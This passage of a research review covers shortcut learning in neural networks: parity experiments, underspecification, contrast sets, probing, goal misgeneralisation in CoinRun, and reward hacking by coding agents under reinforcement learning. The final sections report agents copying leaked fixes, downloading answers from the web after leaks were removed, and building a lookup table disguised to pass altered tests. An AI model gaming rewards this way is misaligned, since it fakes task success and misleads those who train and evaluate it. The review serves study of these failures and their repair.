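and neither group dominates. The researchers measured their gradients on two test sets of equal size, which leaves out this difference in numbers. Adjusting for it reduces the ratio from 8.8 to about 1 for the one-layer networks and from 16.8 to about 1.9 for the two-layer ones. The second figure comes from the end of training, when most of those networks had already found the full rule, so the remaining advantage could be a result of their success.

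The total push also gets weaker. In this example it is 18 per 100 training examples, compared with 50 for a network that has learned nothing from balanced data. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, derived the same reduction for a parity task in which the shortcut uses a separate set of bits. Once the network has fully learned the shortcut, the gradient towards the intended rule shrinks by a factor of

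4*r*(1 − *r*)

which is 0.36 at a ratio of 0.9. In their experiments, stronger or simpler shortcuts did slow the learning of the intended rule, although the networks still learned it eventually, even at a ratio of 0.99. They used plain gradient descent, whereas the five-number study used AdamW, which rescales its steps and so may suffer less from a weaker gradient.

Saturation also doesn't easily explain the results on the task with three answers. At a ratio of 0.5, a network that uses only the first number can give the correct answer a probability of at most about 0.5. At 0.15, it can give one answer a low probability but has to split the rest between the other two. Using only the first number therefore doesn't bring the error close to zero on any example, yet nearly all the two-layer, two-head networks succeeded at both ratios.

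### Why parity is hard for gradient descent

Research on how networks learn parity suggests another explanation. Suppose the label is the parity of the sum of three bits, each 0 or 1. If all eight combinations are equally common, the first bit matches the label in four of them, which is no better than guessing. The same is true of the other two bits and of the parity of any pair. Only the parity of all three bits predicts the label, so a learner that has found two of them gets no feedback that it is making progress.

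Changing how common the combinations are can provide such signs. The table shows how often each partial rule gives the correct label:

| Rule | All combinations equally common | Each bit is 0 three-quarters of the time | Last two bits have an even sum 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | 50% | 62.5% | 90% |
| Second bit | 50% | 62.5% | 50% |
| Parity of first two bits | 50% | 75% | 50% |
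| Parity of all three bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the second column of results, each bit gives some information about the answer, a pair gives more, and all three determine it. (Always answering "even" would score 56%.) A learner can therefore improve by adding one bit at a time.

Without these steps, the difficulty grows very quickly. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studies lists of *n* random bits in which only *k* affect the label. There are 4,060 ways to choose 3 relevant bits from 30, but about 30 million ways to choose 10. An algebraic method can find the right set quickly if the labels contain no errors. Gradient descent relies on correlations, and learners that do so need computation that grows roughly as *n* to the power *k*, at least when the correlations are slightly noisy.

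Networks can still learn small cases of parity. Barak and colleagues trained several kinds of network, including simplified transformers, on inputs of up to 30 bits, of which up to 4 were relevant. The networks often showed no visible progress for a long time and then improved suddenly. The gradient contains a weak signal about which bits are relevant, and training gradually amplifies it, so the networks were not finding the answer by luck. The parity of five numbers should therefore be difficult but not impossible to learn from balanced data, and ten of the one-layer, one-head networks did learn it.

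The two-layer networks may have needed more training. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained transformers on parity for a fixed number of steps and found that adding distinct examples could lower their final accuracy. Accuracy on the training data was low too, so the networks were learning slowly rather than overfitting. The five-number networks trained for about 60,000 steps, and nobody knows how many of the balanced runs would have succeeded with more steps.

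### Partial rules as steps

Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, showed how much difference intermediate steps can make. They wrote each bit as +1 or −1, so that multiplying bits gives their parity, and compared a ten-bit parity with a "staircase" function:

*x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ + … + *x*₁*x*₂…*x*₁₀

The last term of the staircase is the ten-bit parity. The same five-layer network learned the whole staircase almost perfectly but made no progress on the parity alone. It learned the terms in order, using each as a basis for the next. The researchers proved that a specially designed network can learn such functions efficiently. They also point out that when the bits are biased towards one value, as in the second column above, some parities become staircase functions.

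Daniely and Malach (2020) proved a related result for an ordinary two-layer network in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*. In half of their training examples, all the bits were random. In the other half, the relevant bits were either all +1 or all −1, and because there was an odd number of them, each one equalled the label. Each relevant bit therefore matched the label in 75% of all examples, while each of the other bits matched it in 50%. The first step of gradient descent was enough to pick out the relevant bits, and the network then learned to compute the parity from their sum. According to *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025), a one-layer transformer can also learn parity from data with this kind of imbalance.

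Perfectly balanced data may be unusually hard to learn from. In *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025) studied functions that depend on only a few of the input bits. They proved that if each bit leans towards 0 or 1 by a random amount, a two-layer network can, with high probability, learn any such function from a number of examples that grows only as the square of the number of bits. The random lean almost always makes each relevant bit, by itself, informative about the function's output.

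### Did the shortcut teach part of the rule?

These results suggest a rival explanation for the five-number experiments, inferred from the design of the task. *When Data Imbalance Helps* neither proposes nor tests this explanation.

The shortcut gives the right answer exactly when the other four numbers have an even sum. Raising the spurious ratio to 0.9 therefore also changes the inputs, because the other four numbers now have an even sum 90% of the time. When the shortcut is the first number, this is like the last column of the three-bit table, in which the first bit becomes informative and the others do not. When the shortcut is the largest number, all five positions become informative. Each position holds the largest number about a fifth of the time, so its parity matches the label in roughly

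0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%

of the lists.

The network also has to learn which numbers are odd, since it receives them as 20 arbitrary symbols. In the balanced data, lists have an odd sum half the time whether they start with 17 or 16. If the first number is the shortcut and the ratio is 0.9, lists that start with 17 have an odd sum 90% of the time, and lists that start with 16 have one 10% of the time. Learning the shortcut teaches the network to sort the symbols into odd and even, which it also needs to do for the full rule.

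The researchers' measurements are consistent with this. They scored how closely the attention heads' output tracked whether a number was odd or even; the highest possible score was 0.867. In two-layer, two-head networks trained at a ratio of 0.9, the score was already 0.80 when attention to large numbers peaked. At a ratio of 0.5, it was only 0.29 at the corresponding point. So the networks seem to have learned to recognise odd numbers while they were still using the shortcut.

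The rival explanation also predicts that, in the task with three answers, moving the ratio away from 0.33 in either direction should help. The first number's remainder is the most likely answer at 0.5 and the least likely at 0.15, so the first number carries information about the answer at both ratios, while at 0.33 it carries almost none.

The shortcut in the experiments by Qiu and colleagues used different bits from the intended rule, so learning it taught the network nothing it needed later. This could explain why the shortcut slowed learning. The shortcut was also separate from the rule in the XOR task (a two-bit parity), where LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that a third bit can suppress the intended rule. In the five-number task, however, the shortcut is part of the rule.

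However, the explanation has gaps. The first-number shortcut provides only one step, and the network still has to combine the other four numbers without help. Knowing which numbers are odd may make this much easier, but the theorems do not cover this case. Neither explanation directly accounts for the one-layer, one-head networks, which did best on balanced data when the shortcut was the largest number. The two-layer networks may have memorised the balanced lists before they could find the rule, much as larger networks memorised more linear rules in the experiments by Raventós and colleagues.

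### An experiment that would separate the two accounts

The two explanations lead to different predictions about a shortcut that is separate from the numbers. Suppose each list began with an extra symbol, A or B, that matched the label 90% of the time, while the five numbers remained random. A network could learn this shortcut just as thoroughly, and the gradient ratio would again be at least 9. If saturation helps, two-layer networks should succeed much more often than they do with an uninformative extra symbol. If the networks need the partial rule, the extra symbol should not help, because it contains no information about which numbers are odd. It might also slow them down, as in the experiments by Qiu and colleagues.

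Those experiments come close to this test, but they used simpler networks, a different optimiser and an unlimited supply of new examples. A fair test would repeat the five-number study and change only the shortcut.

A second experiment could teach a network the partial rule without the shortcut. Researchers would first train the network to say whether single numbers are odd or even, then train it on the balanced lists. If the rival explanation is right, this should produce more successes than training on the balanced lists alone. Saturation doesn't predict that improvement, because the balanced lists contain no useful shortcut to saturate.

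### Providing the steps without the shortcut

If the rival explanation is right, removing a shortcut is riskier when the shortcut is part of the intended rule. Balancing the backgrounds in bird photographs should not remove a useful step, because the background is not part of recognising the bird. But negation and word overlap are part of judging whether one sentence follows from another, so balancing them could make the full rule harder to learn. This has not been shown for natural language, and pretrained models may already know the partial rules. Such an effect would fit what Swayamdipta and colleagues found, which is that training on WinoGrande failed without some easy examples.

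Designers may be able to keep easier examples that help a model learn the general algorithm by changing the order of the training data. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, studied datasets in which a small fraction of the examples had bits that leaned towards +1, while the rest were balanced. In a random order, the balanced examples obscure the signal from the others. When the network trained on the unbalanced examples first, it could find the relevant bits and then learn from the whole dataset. The researchers proved that, if the unbalanced examples are rare enough, this takes a number of training steps roughly proportional to the number of bits, *d*, while noisy gradient descent on randomly ordered examples needs at least about *d*² steps.

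Another option is to change the labels instead of the inputs. Earlier work made remainders of long sums easier to learn by putting many zeros in the training lists, so that the network had fewer numbers to add. But the training lists then looked different from the test lists. Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus*, instead train with a larger divisor that is a multiple of the real one. In the five-number task, for example, a network could learn the remainder after dividing by 20, which also determines whether the sum is odd. The sum is never more than 95, so this remainder returns to zero at most four times as the sum grows, compared with 47 times when dividing by 2. In their experiments, the method did at least as well as adding zeros, and it worked in some cases with long lists, large divisors and little data where adding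 zeros failed.

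## How can one tell which mechanism the model has learned?

Training accuracy and ordinary test accuracy can't show which mechanism a model has learned, because it can get almost the same score on ordinary sentence pairs whether it uses the overlap rule, the intended rule or a mixture of the two.

### The same training, a hundred times

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT model on MNLI 100 times. Only the random starting weights of the last layer and the order of the training examples differed between runs. On ordinary MNLI pairs, every model scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two models agreed on 93.1% of the pairs on average.

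On the HANS pairs where plain word overlap misleads, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. The range was wide for four of the five kinds of sentence:

| What the HANS pair tests | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrases | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clauses | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunctions | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passives | 0% | 1% | 4% |

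Guessing would score 50%, so even the best of the 100 models had not learned the intended rule. The models differed in how much they relied on overlap.

Small differences on an ordinary test are often just luck in which examples the test contains. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), researchers trained BERT 1,000 times to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases. The standard deviation between runs was 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but they estimated that it would be only 0.21 points on an unlimited supply of similar examples. Luck of this kind can't explain the HANS results. With about 5,000 pairs, it would produce a standard deviation of roughly 0.6 points, and the actual figure was 12. (HANS pairs share templates, so they are not fully independent, but the gap is very large.)

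McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end at many settings of the weights that fit MNLI equally well, and that small accidents determine which one it reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that supports this. In that work, models that did well on the overlap pairs and models that failed lay in separate "basins", regions of low error with higher error between them.

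Variation between training runs makes it hard to judge a cleaned dataset from single runs. If scores have a standard deviation of 12 points across runs, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 17. A researcher who trains one model before cleaning and one after could easily see a gain of 15 points that the cleaning did not cause. With ten runs of each, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to about 5.

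### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can return many different models that do about equally well on ordinary test data. Their simplest example is a forecast of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows at the rate

growth rate = β − 1/D

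where β is the number of people each infected person infects per day and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only the difference between the two terms. If β is 0.3 and D is 10, the rate is 0.2 per day. If β is 0.7 and D is 2, it is also 0.2. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but in the first, 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second, about 4.5%. In the researchers' simulation, the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting process started.

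They contrast this with a structural failure, in which the most accurate model for the training data has to use the shortcut. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they think are cancerous. Their judgement may rest on information the photograph lacks, so a model that uses the ink can be more accurate than one that uses only the skin. Every well-trained model should then have the same defect. In an underspecified case, the intended rule would score as well as the shortcut, so ordinary test accuracy gives no reason to choose it.

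Repeated runs can help distinguish these cases. All 100 BERT models failed on passives, which suggests a shared cause, such as the data or the pretrained model. Their results on swapped subjects and objects varied from run to run, as one would expect from underspecification. Cleaning the data can remove a structural conflict, but the training process stays underspecified as long as more than one rule fits the remaining data.

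D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in many kinds of system. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A much larger pretrained model was more accurate on altered images, but its accuracy on them still varied between runs by up to about 20 times as much as on ordinary images.

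They also trained 100 versions of a large BERT model to rate how similar two sentences are. All of them did about equally well on the ordinary test, but they differed greatly in whether they treated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking". The correlation between a model's gender associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

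### Tests on which the shortcut fails

The most direct test uses examples on which a known shortcut always gives the wrong answer, like the misleading half of HANS. But as the HANS results showed, unfamiliar grammar may lower a model's score, and a model can raise its score by learning a different shortcut.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposes testing models on small groups of similar examples. Experts edit a test example in several small ways that usually change the correct answer. In one case, the model must say whether a sentence correctly describes a picture of two chow dogs of similar colour face to face. The original sentence is true. Three edited versions change the dogs to cats, two to three, or "similarly-colored" to "differently-colored", and all are false.

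A model that checks only the kind of animal would be right about the original and the cats but wrong about the other two. Its accuracy on individual sentences would be 50%, but its contrast consistency would be zero, because a model gets credit only if it answers the whole group correctly. A model that always answers "false" would have 75% accuracy and also zero consistency.

Gardner and colleagues built such sets for ten datasets, and leading models performed up to 25% worse on them. For many of the datasets, one person could produce roughly 1,000 examples in about a week. They advise against using a model to choose the edits, because the test would then reflect that model's weaknesses. They also kept the edits out of the training data, where the edits could give models new shortcuts.

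According to "Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets", contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". Failing one shows that a model doesn't follow the intended rule near the original example, but passing doesn't show that it does, because nobody can write every possible edit of that example.

### Making the shortcut stronger in training

Reif and Schwartz (2023) argue in *Fighting Bias with Bias* that cleaning a dataset can make the remaining shortcuts harder to study, because researchers can't easily measure the effects of subtle shortcuts in balanced data. They propose instead training models on examples where the shortcuts give the right answer, then testing them on examples where the shortcuts give the wrong one.

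To find the anti-shortcut examples without listing any shortcuts, they grouped MNLI pairs that looked similar to a trained RoBERTa model. If most pairs in a group had the same label, they treated the pairs with other labels as anti-shortcut. They removed these from the training set, leaving 79% of it, and trained a larger RoBERTa model on the rest:

| Training data | Ordinary test | Anti-shortcut test | HANS pairs that do not follow |
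|---|---|---|---|
| All of MNLI | 90.4% | 71.9% | 56.5% |
| Random 79% | 90.3% | 71.9% | 55.7% |
| Shortcut-consistent 79% | 88.4% | 50.5% | 2.9% |

(The 88.4% is an average over three ways of choosing the examples.)

Removing the exceptions lowered the model's score by two points on the ordinary test and by almost 54 on HANS, so the ordinary test score barely reflected a very large change in how the model worked. The random set shows that having less data did not cause this change.

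Restoring a fifth of the removed examples closed about half the gap on the anti-shortcut test. Restoring more helped much less, and even with 70% of the removed examples restored, accuracy was lower than with the full dataset. Two standard remedies, applied to the shortcut-consistent data, barely helped. Giving less weight to examples that a weak model found easy raised accuracy from 50.5% to 50.7%, and keeping only the most ambiguous third of the examples raised it to 51.4%.

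This experiment requires training a new model, so it tests a training method rather than an existing model. A failure can also be hard to interpret, because training data with almost no exceptions to a shortcut may not be enough to determine which rule the designers intended.

### Withholding part of the rule

A stricter test is to hide part of the intended rule during training and see whether the model works it out. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, did this with rows of 101 cells, each 0 or 1. Under one rule, a cell's new value at each step is the parity of its old value and those of its two immediate neighbours. Of the eight possible patterns of three cells, Gray chose one and ignored the network's error wherever it occurred, so training never directly showed the network the answer for that pattern.

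Guessing from similar patterns gives the wrong answer here. Changing any one cell reverses the parity, so the patterns most like the hidden one all have the opposite answer. But training still gave indirect evidence of the hidden answer. The network predicted four steps in a row, using each prediction as the input to the next, so a wrong value for the hidden pattern caused later errors in cells that did count.

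With 50 passes through the data, only 8 of 80 networks learned the hidden answer. Gray then repeated the test with 220 passes for the six patterns that no network had learned, and 47 of 60 networks learned the answer. Those 47 could not have copied it from similar patterns.

Gray also tried two rules, D and G, that look at five cells and so have 32 possible patterns. The table shows average accuracy on the hidden patterns:

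| Patterns hidden, out of 32 | Rule D | Rule G |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| 16 | 55.3% | 99.2% |
| 24 | 42.2% | 97.1% |
| 28 | 43.0% | 82.3% |

For rule D, hiding two more patterns cut the number of successes from ten out of ten to zero. Networks could still learn rule G with many more patterns hidden, which Gray attributes to closer links between that rule's patterns. The networks needed the indirect trace. When they predicted only one step of rule D with eight patterns hidden, they scored 63.1%, about the same as always giving the most common hidden answer.

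Another experiment used seven operations on whole numbers, such as shifting the binary digits to the right. The network saw numbers produced by two operations in a row and had to name the operations and apply them to a new number. Gray left one of the 49 ordered pairs out of the training data at a time. Accuracy on the training pairs was always 88–94%, but accuracy on the missing pair ranged from 9% to 73%. So networks with similar accuracy on the training pairs differed greatly in whether what they had learned applied to the missing pair.

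Gray's explanation is that the visible data constrain some missing pairs more tightly than others. A right shift discards the last digit, so different inputs can give the same output, and an approximate version of the operation can be enough for the network. On a right shift followed by exclusive-or, the network's accuracy was only 28.2%. A simple program that built a table for each operation from the same training data, then tried every pair, scored 99.8%. Although this program was told how the task was structured, its success shows that the data contained enough information to determine the answer, and that training did not make the network use it. Adding constraints may make the general rule easier to find, but doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

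### Looking inside the network

Another approach is to examine the model's internal activity. A probe is a small classifier that tries to read a particular feature, such as whether all the hypothesis's words appear in the premise, from a model's internal representation. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, measured how easily a probe could do this:

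compression = bits needed to record the feature by guessing / bits needed with the probe's help

If 1,000 sentence pairs are split evenly between overlap and no overlap, recording each pair's category takes 1,000 bits. A compression of 3.2 reduces this to about 313 bits, and a compression of 4.9 to about 204.

They compared ordinary BERT models with ones trained to rely less on shortcuts. Most of the methods used a weak model to find the easy examples and then reduced their influence, much as Dagaev and colleagues did with images. The models that relied least on the shortcut tended to encode it most clearly. For plain overlap, ordinary training gave a compression of 3.2 and scored 38.9% on the HANS pairs in which the second sentence does not follow from the first. One of the debiasing methods raised the HANS score to 74.0% and the compression to 4.9. The same method also raised both figures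 for a narrower version of the overlap rule.

This doesn't mean that those models were using the shortcut. A probe detects information in a model without showing how the model uses it, and a model may have to detect overlap to avoid relying on it. Retraining the last layer likewise changed how networks used features they already had. But if a model still clearly represents the shortcut, it might easily start using the shortcut again after further training.

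To test which mechanism a model uses, researchers have to intervene on its internal activity. In ablation, they switch off part of the network and see which abilities it loses. In patching, they run the network on an altered input, copy in some of the activity recorded on the original input, and see whether the original answer returns.

Gray switched off layers and used probes in two networks that had fully learned the hidden parity pattern. Switching off the first layer cut accuracy on the pattern to 20.5% in one network and 13.1% in the other, and switching off the second cut it to zero. After the first layer, a probe could read a neighbouring cell's value about 75% of the time, up from 52% before it. A probe could barely read parity until after the second layer, when it was right 98.4% of the time. So the first layer seems to gather the neighbours' values and the second to combine them.

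The patching results were less informative. Restoring the original activity recovered at least 98.6% of the accuracy at every point Gray tried, including the embedding, the layer that encodes the input. Restoring the embedding largely amounts to restoring the input, so this doesn't show where the network computed parity. A more selective ablation in the operations task was more informative. Switching off one attention head lowered accuracy on a withheld pair from 69% to 47% but lowered accuracy on the familiar pairs by only 1.7 points, so that head mattered mainly for the withheld pair.

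Gray also fitted a formula to the networks' outputs and found that it matched parity. With only eight possible patterns, such a formula can match any rule exactly, so the fit confirms which function the networks compute but not how they compute it. Gray acknowledges this limit and cites 2025 work showing that several circuits can implement the same function.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) shows that networks can learn different methods for modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Some networks placed the two numbers on a circle and added their angles, while others averaged the two points and worked out the answer from that average. Both methods solve the task, so a designer who wants a general algorithm may not care which one a network learns. But a researcher who looks for only one of them could wrongly conclude that the network has no general method.

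Large language models can be harder to classify. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues found that the models they studied did arithmetic by combining many partial rules. One neuron might respond when a number falls in a certain range, and another when the answer has a certain remainder. No single rule is enough, but together they often give the right answer. Such a model has learned neither a single shortcut that designers could remove nor the usual step-by-step method. Ye and colleagues could separate the two channels in their graph networks partly because they knew the exact form of both the algorithm and the shortcut.

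### Testing current models

For the largest models, the available evidence is mostly behavioural. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from leading developers on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with one original and three variations. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the variations change the wording, objects or layout.

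The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variations in a family, they averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so they could do the tasks, but not consistently.

Part of this drop would occur even if the model always used the intended method. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on each question would get all four questions in a family right only 0.97⁴, or about 89%, of the time. To find a shortcut, researchers would need to check whether a model keeps failing on the same variation, and whether one change to the question explains those failures. The source of the errors also matters, because visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and a model that fails to see the steam above a mug will give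 the wrong count even if it counts correctly.

The exam also overrepresents known weaknesses, because each original question had to cause at least one error when the researchers tried it four times on each of five models. It is good at finding cases where a model is unreliable, but a failure could come from a shortcut, poor perception or an occasional slip.

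## What happens when the loopholes in reinforcement learning are closed?

In the experiments so far, most of the training examples existed before training began. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own examples by attempting tasks, and training makes the actions that led to a high reward more likely. If the model finds a loophole in one attempt in a thousand, training makes it use the loophole more often, and attempts that use it can soon make up most of the data. Training is in effect a search for loopholes, including ones the designers never thought of.

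Even when the reward is correct, a model can earn it by taking a shortcut if the training tasks never distinguish the intended goal from an easier one. The simplest example comes from a video game.

### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

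"Run to the right" worked on every training level, so the spurious ratio was 1. A program generated a wide variety of levels but always put the coin in the same place. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results, and more randomisation helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level could also find coins elsewhere.

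Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the top right corner, and the agent learned to go to the corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner and made the region larger. Agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

The share of coins collected can make an agent look better than it is, because the coin often lies on the way to the end. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained with the coin at the end got 59.13% of randomly placed coins, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The agent trained this way didn't seek out the coin, and the small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding hazards. Langosco and colleagues therefore measured how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Even the agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it slightly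 less often than if they had hit it only by accident, so they may not have ignored it completely.

### Letting an adversary choose the levels

Randomising the coin is easy once somebody has noticed the problem. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, look for a method that finds the useful levels without knowing the shortcut. It relies on regret:

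regret = best possible reward on a level − the agent's reward on that level

An agent that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is somewhere else.

Ordinary training maximises the average reward over a fixed mix of levels. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels, the corner-running agent's average is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training never reaches the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.01 of it, it may stop at this agent. The researchers prove that such an agent is always among the acceptable results when the share of separating levels is no larger than the margin of error. The proof shows only that training can produce this agent; whether it does depends on what the network learns most easily. In CoinRun, a 2% share of separating levels was enough to help a great deal.

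In minimax regret training, an adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains to reduce it. A corner-running agent would face only levels with the cheese elsewhere, where its regret is close to 1. If the agent can see the whole level and is within 0.01 of the best result under this objective, it is provably also within 0.01 of the best average reward on any mix of the same levels. Group DRO also trains against the worst case, but somebody has to label the groups first.

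The adversary has to look for high regret rather than low rewards. If walls surround the cheese, every agent gets zero reward, so an adversary that looked for low rewards might choose only mazes like this, and the agent would learn nothing. The regret in such a maze is zero because the best possible reward is also zero.

In the grid-maze experiments, ordinary training on randomly drawn levels produced goal misgeneralisation. Existing regret-based methods were more robust to it, and the more advanced ones did best, but agents still sometimes learned the wrong goal. The proof assumes an adversary that always finds the worst levels, and the guarantee weakens in proportion to how far a real adversary falls short of that.

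The method also requires a reward that is correct on the levels the adversary finds. This is easy when the reward is for reaching cheese in a maze. But if the scoring code has a loophole, an agent that uses it gets the highest possible reward and its regret is zero, so the adversary isn't rewarded for choosing tasks that would expose the loophole. Designers then have to fix the reward or the environment itself.

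### Repairing environments for coding agents

A coding agent typically gets a bug report and a copy of a project's code, and earns a reward if its fix passes hidden tests. Many training tasks come from bugs that people have fixed in public projects, so a correct fix already exists. An agent that finds and copies that fix gets the same reward as one that works it out.

Developers often train such agents with GRPO, a method that compares several attempts at the same task. In its simplest form, each attempt gets an "advantage", which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

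advantage = reward of the attempt − average reward of the group

Suppose one of eight attempts copies the answer and gets a reward of 1, while the other seven try to do the task as intended, fail, and get 0. The average reward is 0.125, so the copied answer has an advantage of 0.875 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.125. Training then makes copying more likely and the seven honest attempts less likely.

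Using exposed answers can become a large part of what a model learns. In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that in one early run, agents used exposed answers in 12.33% of all attempts at one type of coding task, but in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. The researchers removed the answers they had found in version histories, build files and spare copies of the code, and stopped agents from changing the test files.

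In the same project, a language model that helped to grade office tasks gave full marks to an attempt in which the system had rejected 90 tool calls as malformed. Soon every attempt at these tasks contained such errors, and the reward collapsed. The developers went back to an earlier version of the model and deducted 0.1 points per error, but performance deteriorated again. Allowing less text and fewer turns per attempt didn't solve the problem either. Ending an attempt with zero reward as soon as it made a malformed call finally kept training stable for the 100 steps they report.

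*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from the technology company Xiaomi, describes a more systematic search. The developers removed leftover files and later versions of the code, restricted network access, and then used another AI agent to look for remaining leaks. The agent found many that the developers had not seen during training, so they repaired the environments and repeated the search until it found no more.

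The developers also kept checking attempts during training and set the reward to zero when a grader confirmed that an attempt had used a leaked answer. In the example of eight attempts, this would make every reward zero, so the model would learn nothing from the group. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final run, though the true rate could be higher because this counts only what the checks caught. Repair may not be the only reason for the low rate, because the developers had also trained the model on examples in which it noticed and corrected its own cheating.

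### When closing one loophole opens another

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of such repairs. They trained teams of agents in 147 environments and examined their attempts every one to three days. During the run they merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. Some fixed crashes or broken tasks, but many closed loopholes. The most common problem, found in 60 environments, was that feedback or error messages contained part of the reference answer.

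Closing one route often led agents to another. After the researchers removed later code versions from one set of tasks, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the code or its fix from the web instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. This resembles the Whac-A-Mole results on images, where balancing the data for one shortcut made another more damaging, but here the agents were looking for an alternative.

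The researchers recommend enforcing the property the task is supposed to have instead of blocking each trick. In one task, agents had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. One agent used an existing compiler to get the outputs of the public test programs and stored them in a table. The environment already tested for this by changing variable names and spacing, but the agent had designed its table to ignore such changes. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289. When the researchers changed the programs more deeply, the table failed on 98.6% of them. They think the complete solution is to use new test programs for every attempt.

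Other loopholes came from unbalanced tests. In part of a graphics task, 93% of the visible test cases expected the program to report a failure. The top three programs scored 0.71–0.76, mostly by always reporting failure, while the best honest one scored 0.37. For problems like this, the researchers often used scores that give no credit for constant answers, such as

score = share of valid cases accepted + share of invalid cases rejected − 1

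The reward applies group balancing, so a program that rejects everything gets 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, however common the invalid cases are, while a perfect program gets 1.

Repairs can also cause harm. Some of the new checks blocked legitimate programs, and mistakenly scoring good work as zero discourages the model from producing it. Zarov and colleagues therefore advise measuring how often a new check wrongly blocks an attempt.

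### Does repair make a model better at programming?

A model that cheats less hasn't necessarily become more skilled. Xiaomi's developers trained a model with and without their grader, and its pass rate kept improving for longer with the grader. But the grader also ranked honest solutions by quality, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the reward for cheating.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, ran a more controlled experiment with SWE-Gym, a collection of coding tasks from public projects. They looked for hidden tests that reject correct fixes or accept wrong ones, such as a fix that handles the reported bug but breaks something nearby. Two language models reviewed the tasks, and the researchers counted an error only if they could reproduce it by running code. Of the distinct fixes that passed in the audited tasks,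 26.1% were wrong, and the researchers could not determine whether another 37.3% were correct.

They then trained a nine-billion-parameter model on different sets of 512 tasks, three times per set. One set contained tasks that had passed the audit. Another contained the same tasks, but with 493 new tests added to 143 of them to catch wrong fixes. Training on both sets used the same random seeds and task order, so the only planned difference was the reward on those 143 tasks. In a sample of passing fixes from training, the new tests caught 25% of the wrong ones.

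The researchers tested the models on two other collections of coding tasks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro:

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, without tasks the starting model never solved | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited, with new tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

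Adding the new tests changed the average by −0.1 percentage points on Verified and +1.1 on Pro, both well within the variation between runs.

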